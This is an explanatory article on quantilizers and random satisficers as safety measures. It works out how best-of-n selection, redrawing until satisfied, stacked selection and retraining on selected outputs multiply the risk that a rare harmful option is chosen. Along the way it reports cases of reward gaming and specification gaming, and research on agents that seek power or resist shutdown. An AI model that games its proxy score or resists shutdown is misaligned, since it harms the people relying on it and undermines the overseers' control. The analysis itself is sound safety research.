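# How repeated sampling weakens the safety of random selection

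## What does choosing at random protect against, and for how many draws?

Random selection can limit the damage an agent does when its goal is slightly wrong. A randomizing agent picks at random from the options that score well, whereas an ordinary optimizing agent takes the one with the highest score. The randomizing agent usually does a little worse by the score. But if the top option scores very high for a bad reason, and hardly anybody would have tried it, the randomizing agent has only a small chance of picking it, while the ordinary optimizer is certain to.

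The idea comes from research on AI safety. Its best-known form is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 workshop paper while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, summarises her main results. Quantilizers come with a theorem that can be proved in a paragraph, but it covers only one draw, and most of the problems start when people draw more than once.

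### Why the highest score is a bad place to look

Agents usually work from a proxy score, a measurable number that stands in for what people want. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects cases where agents raised the score without doing what people wanted. An agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners raised its score by driving in a small circle over a single boost, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that were evolved to walk fast grew large legs and fell over, because falling counted as velocity. MIRI gives a more worrying hypothetical, in which a powerful agent is told to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it crashes the market.

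Suppose the proxy score is good on ordinary options, meaning those likely under a trusted base distribution γ, such as the distribution of what a careful person might do. If the score misses the true value by k on average across draws from γ, it can still be very wrong on rare options. An option that turns up once in a million draws can have a score that is too high by a million times k, because that error adds only k to the average. Spot checks on typical options would almost never find it.

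A maximizer will pick an overestimated option, because it searches every option for the highest score and overestimating an option raises its score. The same weakness appears when a second, learned model scores a language model's answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out that taking the top-scored response is vulnerable to gaming when the scores are accurate only on typical responses.

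Picking at random removes the search that might otherwise favor bad options. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely to be sound, whereas someone who optimizes as hard as possible might end up choosing only from the bad ones. This protection requires that the heap is large, that few of the apples are rotten, and that the person takes only one.

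### Satisficers and quantilizers

The simplest randomizing agent is a random satisficer. It has a fixed threshold t, treats every option with a score of at least t as good enough, and picks among those at random. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, use a version that gives each acceptable option the same chance. More generally the agent can draw in proportion to γ:

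P(a) = γ(a) / γ(all options scoring at least t), if a scores at least t; otherwise P(a) = 0.

The equal-chance version is what this gives when γ itself treats all options alike.

A q-quantilizer has a fixed share where the satisficer has a fixed threshold. Rank the options by proxy score and go down from the top until the options passed make up a fraction q of γ. The agent then draws from that top slice in proportion to γ:

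Options above the cut have probability P(a) = γ(a)/q, and options below it have P(a) = 0. The option that straddles the cut gets the remaining probability.

Suppose q = 0.01 and the three best-scoring options have base probabilities of 0.004, 0.003 and 0.005. Dividing by q gives the top two probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3. The third would get 0.5, but only part of it fits inside the top 1%, so it gets the remaining 0.3. With q = 1, the quantilizer reproduces γ, which amounts to imitation. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer over the options that γ can produce.

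A random satisficer is a quantilizer whose threshold determines q. Let q be the total probability that γ assigns to options that meet the threshold. The satisficer then picks each acceptable option a with probability γ(a)/q and never picks any other, which is the quantilizer's formula when no option straddles the cutoff. So anything one can prove about quantilizers with that q also holds for random satisficers.

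The difference matters a lot in practice. If the threshold is "make a profit this year", perhaps half of all ordinary business plans clear it, and the satisficer behaves much like a careful person. If the threshold is "multiply the money by fifty", perhaps one ordinary plan in a million clears it, and many of the plans that do may be frauds or forecasting errors. With q at one in a million, the agent is close to a maximizer, though its designer only raised the threshold. A quantilizer's designer sets q directly and accepts whatever score results.

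An old objection to satisficing, which MIRI also discusses, is that an agent that only has to meet a threshold might do so by building a maximizer, since maximizers are good at meeting thresholds. This objection is fair for an agent that may pick any acceptable option, but weaker for one that draws from γ, because careful people rarely hand their decisions to a maximizer and the agent can raise the probability of that choice only by a limited factor.

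### The 1/q bound

That limited factor is 1/q, because a q-quantilizer chooses each option a with probability at most γ(a)/q. Options above the cut get exactly this probability and options below it get zero, so the bound only needs proof for the option at the cut, b. Let A be the total base probability of the options ranked above b. The running total reaches q at b, so A + γ(b) is at least q. The probability left for b is 1 − A/q = (q − A)/q, which is therefore at most γ(b)/q.

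Now attach to each option a harm h(a) that is zero or more, known to nobody. The quantilizer's expected harm is the sum of P(a)·h(a) over all options. Replace each P(a) by its upper limit and the sum becomes

Σ γ(a)·h(a)/q = (1/q) × the expected harm of one draw from γ.

A 0.1-quantilizer does at most 10 times the expected harm of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. If h(a) is 1 for harmful options and 0 for the rest, expected harm is the probability of harm. If the base risk, the probability of harm in one draw from γ, is ε, then the quantilizer's risk per draw is at most ε/q. The factor 1/q is the rule's multiplier, the largest factor by which it can increase any option's base probability.

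This is appealing because the designer doesn't need to know what the harmful options are, as long as γ rarely produces them.

Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer achieves the highest expected proxy score of any selection rule that keeps expected harm within 1/q times that of γ, whatever the harm function. All the harm could come from any single option, so such a rule must choose each option a with probability at most γ(a)/q. The q-quantilizer maximizes expected score under these caps because it gives the highest-scoring option as much probability as its cap allows, then does the same for the next highest, and continues until the probability runs out.

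A rule therefore has no worst-case guarantee if it gives any probability to an option that γ never produces. Carey notes that this applies to some compromises that look sensible, such as adding a bonus for resembling human behaviour to the agent's proxy score and then taking the single best option. When options form a continuum, each one has a base probability of zero, so there is no limit on how harmful that choice could be.

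"Best" here means best for a designer who knows nothing about which options are harmful except that γ rarely produces them. A designer who can recognise some harmful options should remove them first. The theorem doesn't determine which q to use. If a draw from γ has an average hidden loss of k, the average loss can be as high as 10k at q = 0.1 and 100k at q = 0.01. Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 improves the guarantee only if the average score in the top 1% exceeds the average score in the top 10% by more than 90k. For many tasks it won't, and for some the best guarantee comes from plain imitation.

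### Why harm must not go below zero

The proof multiplies an upper limit on probability by h(a). That step fails when h(a) is negative, meaning that an option does hidden good.

Suppose one in a hundred ordinary plans does 1,000 units of hidden damage, another one in a hundred does 1,000 units of hidden good, and the rest do neither. The average hidden harm of γ is zero, and so is 100 times that average. But if the damaging plan has the highest proxy score, a 0.01-quantilizer always picks it and never picks the good plan that offset it in the average, so it does 1,000 units of damage every time.

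Carey shows how the guarantee depends on the limits on hidden effects. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, every rule except copying γ exactly can do arbitrarily badly. If hidden good is at most c, there is still a guarantee, but it is worse by c(1 − q)/q, which is 99c when q = 0.01. If hidden damage is limited but hidden good is not, either pure maximizing or pure imitation has a better guarantee than anything in between.

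Counting only damage, with no credit for good, always restores the bound. In the example, γ then does 10 units of damage on average, the bound allows 1,000, and the quantilizer reaches that limit. This is mathematically sound, but it makes the base distribution look much worse, perhaps hopelessly so for actions with large and unpredictable consequences. Taylor saw this problem herself. MIRI lists among the known weaknesses of quantilizers the case where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. A probability of harm can't be negative, so ε/q holds without this complication.

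Carey also tested the method on three simple video-game tasks, giving the agents a misleading proxy score and recordings of people playing. In a car-on-a-hill task, the proxy was distance to the right, while the true aim was to reach the finish quickly. Agents trained to maximize the proxy gamed it in all three tasks, and quantilizers beat them on true performance each time. A 0.01-quantilizer also did much better than plain imitation at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including video pinball, the only task where the theorem applied.

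This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies to an exact draw from an exactly known γ. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks imitating the best recordings, and there were only 380 recordings of pinball, so the top 1% was about four games. The experiments support random selection over maximizing a bad score, but they provide little evidence about risks as rare as one in a million.

### One draw, in numbers

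Suppose that q = 0.01, the base risk ε is one in a million, and all the harmful options are at the very top of the ranking. The quantilizer makes each of them 100 times as likely as it is under γ, so one draw carries a risk of one in ten thousand. Here are some other rules applied to the same options.

| Selection rule | Multiplier | Risk in one draw |
|---|---|---|
| Draw straight from γ | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
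| 0.1-quantilizer | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Random satisficer whose threshold 1 draw from γ in 100,000 clears | 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Maximizer | no limit | certain |

Assuming that all the harmful options rank at the top is pessimistic, but it seems right here because the harmful options that matter are the ones the proxy score overrates, and overrating moves them up the ranking. If the harmful options were spread evenly through the ranking, the top 1% would contain 1% of them, and the quantilizer's risk would be one in a million, the same as the base distribution's. If they all ranked below the cut, its risk would be zero.

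### Safe compared with what?

The bound limits the ratio of the agent's risk to γ's, so it doesn't guarantee any absolute level of safety. If the base risk ε is one in a thousand, the same 0.01-quantilizer may do harm as often as once in ten draws. Once ε is as large as q, the bound is useless because it allows harm with probability 1.

A great deal therefore depends on γ, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions are supposed to come from. The usual answer is human behaviour. But a model that predicts one careful person extremely well might put 99.5% of γ on the action the person would take. The other 0.5% is mostly the model's own error. If those errors score higher than the real action, a 0.01-quantilizer picks one of them half the time.

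Checking γ is hard too. A tester would have to see about three million draws, all of them harmless, to be 95% confident that the base risk is below one in a million.

Random selection also does not protect against harmful options that are common among the high scorers. Turner and Tadepalli use Pac-Man to show how such options can become common. Suppose the game can end in three ways: a ghost kills Pac-Man at once, or he survives and reaches either a cherry or an apple. Of the six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings, two make death the best ending and four make one of the survival endings the best, because survival leaves more endings open. They prove that, under certain symmetry conditions, quantilizers similarly tend to favour options that keep more outcomes within reach. Surviving a ghost is harmless, but they worry about capable agents that keep their options open by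 gaining resources or resisting shutdown.

MIRI is more hopeful, arguing that a quantilizer is less likely to seize resources if doing so is bizarre under γ. Both views can be right, depending on γ. A γ modelled on careful people makes such plans rare, so the 1/q bound strongly limits how often the quantilizer picks them. A γ that is uniform over all possible plans gives no such assurance, because nobody knows what share of those plans involve seizing resources.

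Even with a good γ and a sensible q, the one-in-ten-thousand figure covers only a single decision, in which the agent draws once and people act on the result. People don't often use a tool this way, and the arithmetic depends on what they do instead. They may draw fifty plans and keep the best, which is best-of-n selection with n = 50. They may look at plans one at a time and redraw until they like one. They may act on every draw, one after another for years, and Taylor had already found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in this case. Or they may run ten thousand copies of the agent at once, each drawing only once.

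## What happens when someone draws several times and keeps the best?

Suppose a user asks the 0.01-quantilizer of the running example for fifty plans, reads them all and carries out the best one. Each plan has a one in ten thousand chance of being harmful. If harmful plans are the ones that look best, the user will choose a harmful plan whenever the fifty include one. The risk is then about 0.5%, or one in two hundred, even though the user acts only once.

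People often select outputs this way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual method for language models, which is to generate between 4 and 64 responses, score them with a reward model (a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer), and keep the highest-scoring one.

### How best-of-n changes the odds

An option's rank u is the share of γ that scores no higher than it does. An option at rank 0.99 scores higher than 99% of what γ produces. We assume for now that no options tie and that none takes up a noticeable share of γ, so the rank of one draw directly from γ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

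Now draw n options and keep the highest. The kept option has a rank below u only if all n draws do, and since the draws are independent, the probability of that is u multiplied by itself n times, or uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the kept option's rank:

n·u^(n−1)

A single draw has a density of 1 at every rank, so this expression is also the factor by which best-of-n changes the probability of an option at rank u. With n = 100, options at the very top become 100 times as likely, and options at rank 0.99 become 37 times as likely. Options at rank 0.95 become slightly less likely, and options near the middle are almost never chosen. The factor is largest at u = 1, where it equals n, so the multiplier of best-of-n is n.

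A shorter derivation of the multiplier needs no assumptions about ties or ranks. A selector can keep option a only if it is drawn, and the probability that it appears at least once in n draws is at most n·γ(a). The probability of keeping it is therefore also at most n·γ(a). This bound holds however the selector chooses among the draws, whether by proxy score, by personal taste or with intent to cause harm.

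The true factor is smaller for common options, since a probability of one half can at most double. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses this case, a fair coin with one preferred side, to correct a formula that many earlier papers had treated as exact.

That formula concerns the KL divergence from γ, which is the average logarithm of the factor by which the selection rule changed an option's probability, taken over the options that the rule actually picks. For best-of-n the logarithm of the factor is log n + (n − 1)·log u. Under the density above, log u averages −1/n, so the KL divergence comes to

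log n − (n − 1)/n.

At n = 100 the formula gives 4.61 − 0.99 = 3.62 nats. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper limit on the KL divergence. It is nearly exact when the n draws rarely repeat an option, which is usual for long texts. It is far too high for the coin, because the coin's KL divergence never exceeds log 2, however many times one flips it.

### Best-of-100 compared with a 0.01-quantilizer

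A common shortcut for building a q-quantilizer is to draw 1/q options and return the best. Both rules have a multiplier of 1/q, but they produce different distributions. The 0.01-quantilizer chooses evenly from only the top 1% of γ. Best-of-100 returns an option below the top 1% about 37% of the time, because none of its hundred draws came from the top 1%. When it does return an option from the top 1%, that option is more likely to be near the very top.

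| | Best-of-100 | 0.01-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 100 | 100 |
| KL divergence from γ | 3.62 nats | 4.61 nats |
| Chance of a pick from the top 1% | 63% | 100% |
| Average rank of the pick | 0.990 | 0.995 |

The quantilizer's KL divergence is log(1/q), because it raises the probability of every option it can pick by the same factor. For the same maximum factor, it also gets a better average rank than keeping the best of several draws, which follows from Taylor's optimality theorem.

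When the KL divergence is the same, the result reverses and best-of-100 does slightly better than a quantilizer. A quantilizer with a KL divergence of 3.62 nats has q = 0.027 and an average rank of 0.987. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-N Sampling* proves more generally that best-of-n gets essentially the highest possible win rate against the base model for a given KL divergence.

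For a designer worried about rare disasters, the multiplier matters more than the KL divergence. KL divergence is an average, so it can stay modest even when a selection rule makes some harmful options vastly more likely. A rule limited only to a KL divergence of 3.62 nats can put about 31% of its probability on harmful options that γ produces once in a million draws. Best-of-100 has the same KL divergence but puts at most 0.01% on those options.

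*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* describes a related problem in training. If the errors in the proxy score are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger, a model can reach an arbitrarily high proxy score under a KL penalty while its true value stays the same as before training.

Rényi divergences are a family of measures that put more weight on the largest factors as a parameter α rises. As α goes to infinity, the Rényi divergence becomes the logarithm of the multiplier. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound on the Rényi divergence for best-of-n, and this bound becomes log n as α goes to infinity.

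The multiplier depends on how the final option is chosen as well as on the number of draws. Someone could draw 10,000 options from γ and then choose at random among the best 100. The draws include 10,000·γ(a) copies of option a on average, and each copy has at most a 1 in 100 chance of being chosen, so the multiplier is at most 100. Keeping only the best of the 10,000 draws has a multiplier of 10,000.

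### Keeping the best of n draws from a quantilizer

The 1/q bound implies that n draws from a q-quantilizer include option a with probability at most n·γ(a)/q, so the multiplier for the whole procedure is n/q.

The harm works out the same way, starting from a risk of at most ε/q per draw. If the selector ranks harmful options above everything else, the kept option is harmful whenever the pile contains at least one, which happens with a probability of at most

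1 − (1 − ε/q)ⁿ.

In the running example, with q = 0.01, ε/q is one in ten thousand.

| Draws (n) | Multiplier (n/q) | Risk if harmful options rank highest | Risk if harm is unrelated to rank | Risk if harmful options rank lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% | practically zero |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% | practically zero |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.01% | practically zero |
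| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 63% | 0.01% | practically zero |
| 100,000 | 10,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.01% | practically zero |

When harmful options rank highest, the risk of selecting one grows almost in proportion to n at first and flattens only because a probability can't exceed 1. It passes one half at about 6,900 draws. With enough draws, the best option the quantilizer can produce is almost certain to be among them, and the selector picks it. The whole process then acts as a maximizer, even though q hasn't changed.

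Taking 100 draws from the 0.01-quantilizer and keeping the best gives a user the same multiplier, and the same 1% risk, as one draw from a 0.0001-quantilizer.

### Where the harmful options rank

The last three columns of the table differ enormously, and nothing separates them except the position of the harmful options in the selector's ranking. Let H(u) be the probability that an option at rank u is harmful, with ranks now taken among the quantilizer's own draws. The risk after n draws is

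∫ H(u)·n·u^(n−1) du, taken from 0 to 1.

If H is the same at every rank, it comes out of the integral and the risk doesn't depend on n. If the harmful options fill the bottom of the ranking, the selector keeps one only when every draw is harmful, so drawing more makes selection safer. Two draws reduce a risk of one in ten thousand to one in a hundred million.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use the same integral as above, with true value in place of harm. They prove that best-of-n can remove turns from the underlying curve but never add any. So if harm H only rises with rank, more draws never reduce the risk.

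If the harmful options sit in a narrow band just below the top, the risk rises and then falls as the number of draws, n, increases. For a band around rank 0.99, the risk peaks near n = 100, at about 37 times the one-draw risk. By n = 1,000 it is far below the one-draw risk, because the draws almost always include a harmless option that ranks above the band.

Their result about the top of the ranking is more troubling for anyone who tests a system before using it. Changing what lies in the top share δ of the ranking can change the outcome of best-of-n only when at least one draw lands there, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. The top δ therefore rarely affects the outcome of a test until n reaches about 1/δ.

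In the running example, the harmful options are the top ten-thousandth of the quantilizer's draws. A tester who tries best-of-10 will get a harmful option in about one in a thousand trials, and may well never see one. A user who then moves to best-of-10,000 will get one in most trials. Gui and colleagues advise against extrapolating a rising quality curve beyond the largest n anyone has measured.

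The harm from overrated options as n grows depends on the kind of error in the score. Gui and colleagues analyze scores that are the sum of a bounded true value and an independent random error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true value of the kept option keeps improving as n grows. If the errors have fatter, exponential tails, it levels off. If the errors are heavy-tailed, it eventually falls back to the average of a random draw, because the highest scores then reflect large errors and almost nothing about true value.

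That last case is fairly mild for rare harm, even though it sounds like the worst one. If an extreme score carries no information about true value, harmful options are about as common at the top as anywhere else, and the risk returns to the middle column of the risk table. The risk reaches 63% only when errors go together with harm. For instance, a fraudulent investment plan may show a high forecast profit *because* it is fraudulent.

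The same authors show that even bell-curve errors can make best-of-n worse than picking at random. This happens when the score is noisiest for the worst options, because the noisiest options get the most extreme scores.

The selector may have information that the proxy score leaves out. Suppose a careful user recognises nine out of ten harmful plans and ranks them last, but finds the tenth kind more attractive than any harmless plan. With one draw the user has no choice to make, and the risk is 0.01%. With two draws it falls to about 0.002%. By ten draws it is back to 0.01%, at a thousand it is 1%, and at ten thousand it is 9.5%. Good judgement helps a lot when n is small, but after the second draw the risk rises with every further draw, at a tenth of the earlier rate. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* likewise stresses that the method's value depends critically on the quality of the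 score.

### Selections stack

If someone draws m options and keeps the best, does this n times, and then keeps the best of the n winners, the final winner is the best of all n·m draws, as long as the same ranking is used each time. Each first-stage winner has a rank below u with probability u^m, so all n of them do with probability u^(nm), the same as for the best of n·m draws.

Repeated quantilizing compounds in the same way. A q-quantilizer that uses another q-quantilizer as its base distribution is a q²-quantilizer over the original γ. For example, the top 1% of the top 1% is the top 0.01%. In the running example, one round of 0.01-quantilizing carries a 0.01% risk and two rounds carry a 1% risk. Three rounds draw from the top millionth of γ, where every option is harmful.

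If the stages use different rankings, the product of the multipliers is still an upper limit on how much the risk increases. The actual risk may be much lower, because options wrongly ranked high in the first stage may not rank high in the second.

### Retraining on selected outputs

Drawing a million options to keep one takes a lot of compute, but retraining removes this practical limit on selection. A developer can train a model to imitate its own selected outputs, so that one draw from the new model replaces n draws from the old one. The developer can then select from the new model's outputs and train again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists this loop of sampling, selecting and fine-tuning as the way many production models are trained.

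Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind based a training method, *BOND*, on the stacking rule. When n is large, best-of-n takes a lot of computation to imitate and is hard to estimate, so they imitate best-of-2 repeatedly. At each stage, the model learns to match the better of two draws from an "anchor", a slightly older copy of itself. They then update the anchor toward the current model.

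Applying best-of-n M times in succession gives best-of-n^M, so ten rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-1,024 and twenty rounds to best-of-1,048,576. On a summarization task, the reward model's scores soon stopped improving for models that imitated a fixed best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16, but kept rising for the repeated version. Google used a refined form of the repeated method for its open models Gemma 1.1 and CodeGemma 1.1.

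Each round at most doubles the risk. But if the base distribution carries a risk of one in a million and the harmful options rank highest, twenty exact rounds would raise the risk of a single draw to 65%. A quantilizer wouldn't fix this if its designer used the retrained model as the new γ, because the 1/q bound would then multiply a base risk of 65%.

Real training is less exact. In the early rounds, a finite training set will usually contain no examples of a one-in-a-million output, so whether that output becomes more or less likely depends on how the model generalizes from similar outputs. The refined method also penalizes the model for moving away from the anchor, but the anchor keeps moving too, so the penalty slows the drift from the original model without limiting how far it can go.

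Sessa and colleagues conjecture that their approach resists gaming of the reward model better than ordinary training does, because it uses only ranks. An absurdly inflated score counts for no more than one that is barely the highest. This removes one danger, but it doesn't help when a harmful option ranks first.

A loop of sampling and selection sometimes arises without anyone designing it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) starts from the way people use image generators such as Midjourney. The user gets four images for a prompt and asks for a larger version of one. The larger versions end up in public datasets, and developers may train later models on those images.

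In the paper's model, each image x has a hidden reward r(x), and the user picks one of K candidates with probability proportional to e^r(x). Each round of retraining then multiplies the probability of x by a factor that is always below K. If retraining repeats indefinitely on selected outputs alone, the average of e^r(x) approaches the highest value that the first model could reach, and its variance approaches zero.

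Suppose users make such soft choices, and one image in a million is of a type with a reward one unit above all others. When such an image appears beside three ordinary ones, the user picks it 48% of the time instead of 25%, so the type's share of outputs at first grows by a factor of about 1.9 per round. After 22 rounds it makes up roughly 64% of all outputs. If users always picked it when it appeared, it would reach that share in ten rounds.

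Enough fresh data can stop this. Let s be the share of selected outputs in each round's training data, with the rest coming from the original distribution. If the multiplier so far is M, the next one is at most (1 − s) + s·K·M. When s is below 1/K, this bound settles at a limit of (1 − s)/(1 − s·K), however many rounds follow. With four candidates (K = 4) and 20% selected outputs (s = 0.2), the multiplier never exceeds 4.

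Ferbach and colleagues prove that the KL divergence also stays limited when every step includes real data, while the expected reward still ends higher than it started. In the example of the rare image type, that type's share stays at about ten in a million indefinitely if half the data is real and half is selected outputs, but climbs to about 80% if nine-tenths is selected outputs.

Later work finds that real data is a weaker safeguard when the selectors are unreliable. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports experiments on a standard set of small images. Ordinary selection filled the model's output with airplanes, the most preferred class. Attacks on 20% of the preference pairs corrupted the process, and mixing in a limited amount of real data did not defend against them.

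In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) model users' preferences as drifting toward whatever the generator currently produces, rather than staying fixed. When the generator is trained only on selected outputs, an item with a large enough head start takes over completely and users come to prefer it, so the winner depends on early luck. This matters for safety because users whose tastes have followed the model can no longer check it independently.

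With enough reference data, their system has a single stable outcome, whatever the starting point, but the amount needed may be large. At a moderate sharpness of choice (τ = 1 in their notation), their general sensitivity bound guarantees a single stable outcome only if selected outputs make up less than about 0.7% of the training data. Larger shares could also lead to one, but that bound can't prove it.

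*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports some hopeful results from repeated rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to score well with a reward model. In its simulations, the gap between reward-model score and true quality shrank over the rounds because the reward models became more accurate. Gains began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation always remained.

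This fits the arithmetic of stacking, which applies when the ranking stays the same. Better reward models can move harmful options down the ranking between rounds. The most robust variant in that study restarted each round from the original model. Restarting prevents the multipliers from building up, but it made the variant somewhat less flexible.

### Selection in bits

It is convenient to count selection in bits because the logarithms of multipliers add when the multipliers are combined. A q-quantilizer applies log2(1/q) bits of selection, which is 6.6 bits for q = 0.01. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law* gives the general version, in which taking the first draw that falls in some subset produces a KL divergence equal to the negative logarithm of that subset's probability.

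Keeping the best of 100 draws can add as much as 6.6 bits to the multiplier, and keeping the best of 10,000 can add up to 13.3. If harmful options have a base risk of one in a million, a multiplier of 19.9 bits raises the upper bound on that risk to 1. A 0.01-quantilizer followed by best-of-10,000 can reach that multiplier (6.6 + 13.3 = 19.9 bits), so the bound no longer rules anything out.

One argument on AI safety forums for dismissing quantilizers altogether is that a quantilizer with q = 2^−b is equivalent, up to a constant number of bits, to a perfect optimizer that may output only b bits. Researchers have long considered limiting an AI's output and don't regard it as a satisfactory solution, so by this argument they shouldn't be satisfied with quantilizers either.

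Half of the equivalence is easy to prove. Suppose an optimizer picks an entry by number from a list of random draws from γ. A list of 2^b draws contains an option from the top 2^−b of γ about 63% of the time. A list five times as long contains one more than 99% of the time, and numbering its entries takes only 2.3 more bits. So an optimizer with slightly more than b bits of output can reach the quantilizer's top slice.

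The other half is the claim that if a b-bit message describes an excellent strategy, a quantilizer with about b bits of selection will do as well. This requires a base distribution γ that gives every strategy that takes b bits to describe a probability of around 2^−b, as it would if γ produced random computer programs. The claim fails if γ imitates careful people, because a strategy can have a short description even if no careful person would ever use it.

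The "constant number of bits" is also a problem because each extra bit can double the risk, even though a constant is harmless when studying how performance grows with b. Ten extra bits raise the multiplier by a factor of 1,024, and twenty raise it by a factor of about a million. Two agents can be equivalent in the forum argument's sense when one has a one in ten thousand chance of doing harm and the other is certain to do harm.

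The list protects people by limiting what the optimizer can choose. If the optimizer can only pick one of 100 fair draws from γ, it is doing best-of-100, and no option becomes more than 100 times as likely as under γ. There is no such limit if the optimizer can send any seven bits it chooses to a machine that will do whatever they encode. The forum argument is correct that a quantilizer is a kind of optimizer with a small output, but it leaves out that γ determines what the output can mean.

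An optimizer with a fixed list picks the same entry every time it runs, but a quantilizer makes a new random choice each time. A user who dislikes the quantilizer's first answer can therefore ask for another.

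## Does redrawing until a person is satisfied have the same effect?

The effect depends on how the person chooses a plan. Suppose two users each draw thirty plans from the quantilizer and carry out one. The first reads all thirty and keeps the favourite, which is best-of-30, with a multiplier of 30. The second wants a plan that fits the budget, rejects the first 29 because they don't, and stops at the thirtieth because it does. The second user's risk depends on how often they accept a plan and which kinds they accept, not on the number of draws.

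### A fixed standard

The selector draws options from a source, such as the 0.01-quantilizer, and each draw is option a with probability P(a). A selector has a fixed standard if they accept option a with the same probability s(a) regardless of what they have seen before. The acceptance rate α is the sum of P(a)·s(a) over all options.

To end up with option a on the k-th draw, the selector has to refuse k − 1 draws, then receive a and accept it. The probability of this is (1 − α)^(k−1)·P(a)·s(a). Adding up over every possible k gives

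P(a)·s(a)/α.

This is the source distribution conditioned on acceptance. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses the same procedure for language models under its usual name, rejection sampling. Since s(a) can't exceed 1, no option becomes more than 1/α times as likely as it was under the source. Since k appears only in a factor that is the same for every option, the plans a selector accepts on the third draw have the same mix as those accepted on the 300th.

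The random satisficer is a special case, because drawing from γ until an option clears the threshold produces exactly its distribution, with α equal to q. If the source is already a quantilizer, the multipliers combine as before, to at most 1/(q·α). A user who accepts one in twenty of the 0.01-quantilizer's plans can therefore make an option at most 2,000 times as likely as it is under γ.

### The odds rule

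The risk depends on two acceptance rates, one for harmful options and one for harmless ones. Let r be the risk of one draw from the source. A draw is both harmful and acceptable with probability r times the first rate, and both harmless and acceptable with probability (1 − r) times the second. Dividing one by the other gives

odds that an accepted option is harmful = r/(1 − r) × (acceptance rate for harmful options / acceptance rate for harmless options).

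In the running example r is 0.01%, so the odds of a harmful plan start at 1 to 9,999. Suppose the user accepts half of the harmful plans, because their promised benefits are so large, and only 5% of the harmless ones. The ratio of these acceptance rates is 10, so the odds become 10 to 9,999, and the accepted plan is harmful about 0.1% of the time, however many draws it took.

A user may also run out of patience and leave with nothing. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the chance of accepting anything within N draws as 1 − (1 − α)^N. The quality of an accepted draw doesn't depend on N. The numbers below compare this user with one who keeps the best of N draws when the harmful plans look best.

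| Draws allowed (N) | Chance of accepting any plan | Chance of ending up with a harmful plan | Share of accepted plans that are harmful | Risk if the user keeps the best of N instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.005% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.014% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.064% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 300 | practically 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 63% |

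More draws do raise this user's overall risk at first, but only because they make it likelier that the user acts at all.

Using a fixed standard does not make redrawing safe. A user who accepts a fraction α of plans draws 1/α times on average, so accepting one plan in twenty takes about twenty draws and has the same maximum multiplier as best-of-20. Making the standard stricter has the same effect as adding draws in best-of-n. Dorner and colleagues prove that, as compute grows, the two methods converge to the same accuracy, which depends on how well the score separates right from wrong at the very top of its range. For rare harm, a strict standard can be worse than best-of-n. If the user accepts only the best-looking ten-thousandth of the quantilizer's plans, and those are the harmful ones, every accepted plan is harmful. Under best-of-10,000, which takes the same number of draws on average,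 the chance that the chosen plan is harmful is 63%.

Being strict does not add risk if the user rejects harmful plans at least as often as harmless ones. If the user accepts 50% of the harmless plans and 5% of the harmful ones, a harmful plan is one tenth as likely to be accepted as a harmless one, and the risk falls to 0.001%, or one in 100,000. A user who is ten times as strict with both kinds, accepting 5% and 0.5%, faces the same risk but takes longer to find an acceptable plan.

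The same rule applies to overseers who reject an agent's plans. An overseer who approves 90% of harmless plans and 10% of harmful ones cuts the risk of ending up with a harmful plan from 0.01% to about 0.001%, even though the agent submits a new plan after every rejection. But an overseer who rejects every plan that forecasts less than 20% growth may be selecting for fraudulent forecasts.

### Standards that rise

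Real people often don't have a fixed standard. They see a good plan and start to wonder whether there is a better one.

Suppose a user looks at one plan and then redraws until something beats it. If the first plan had rank t, the accepted plan is equally likely to fall anywhere between t and 1. Averaging over t, the probability that it falls in the top share δ of the source's ranking is

δ·(1 + ln(1/δ)).

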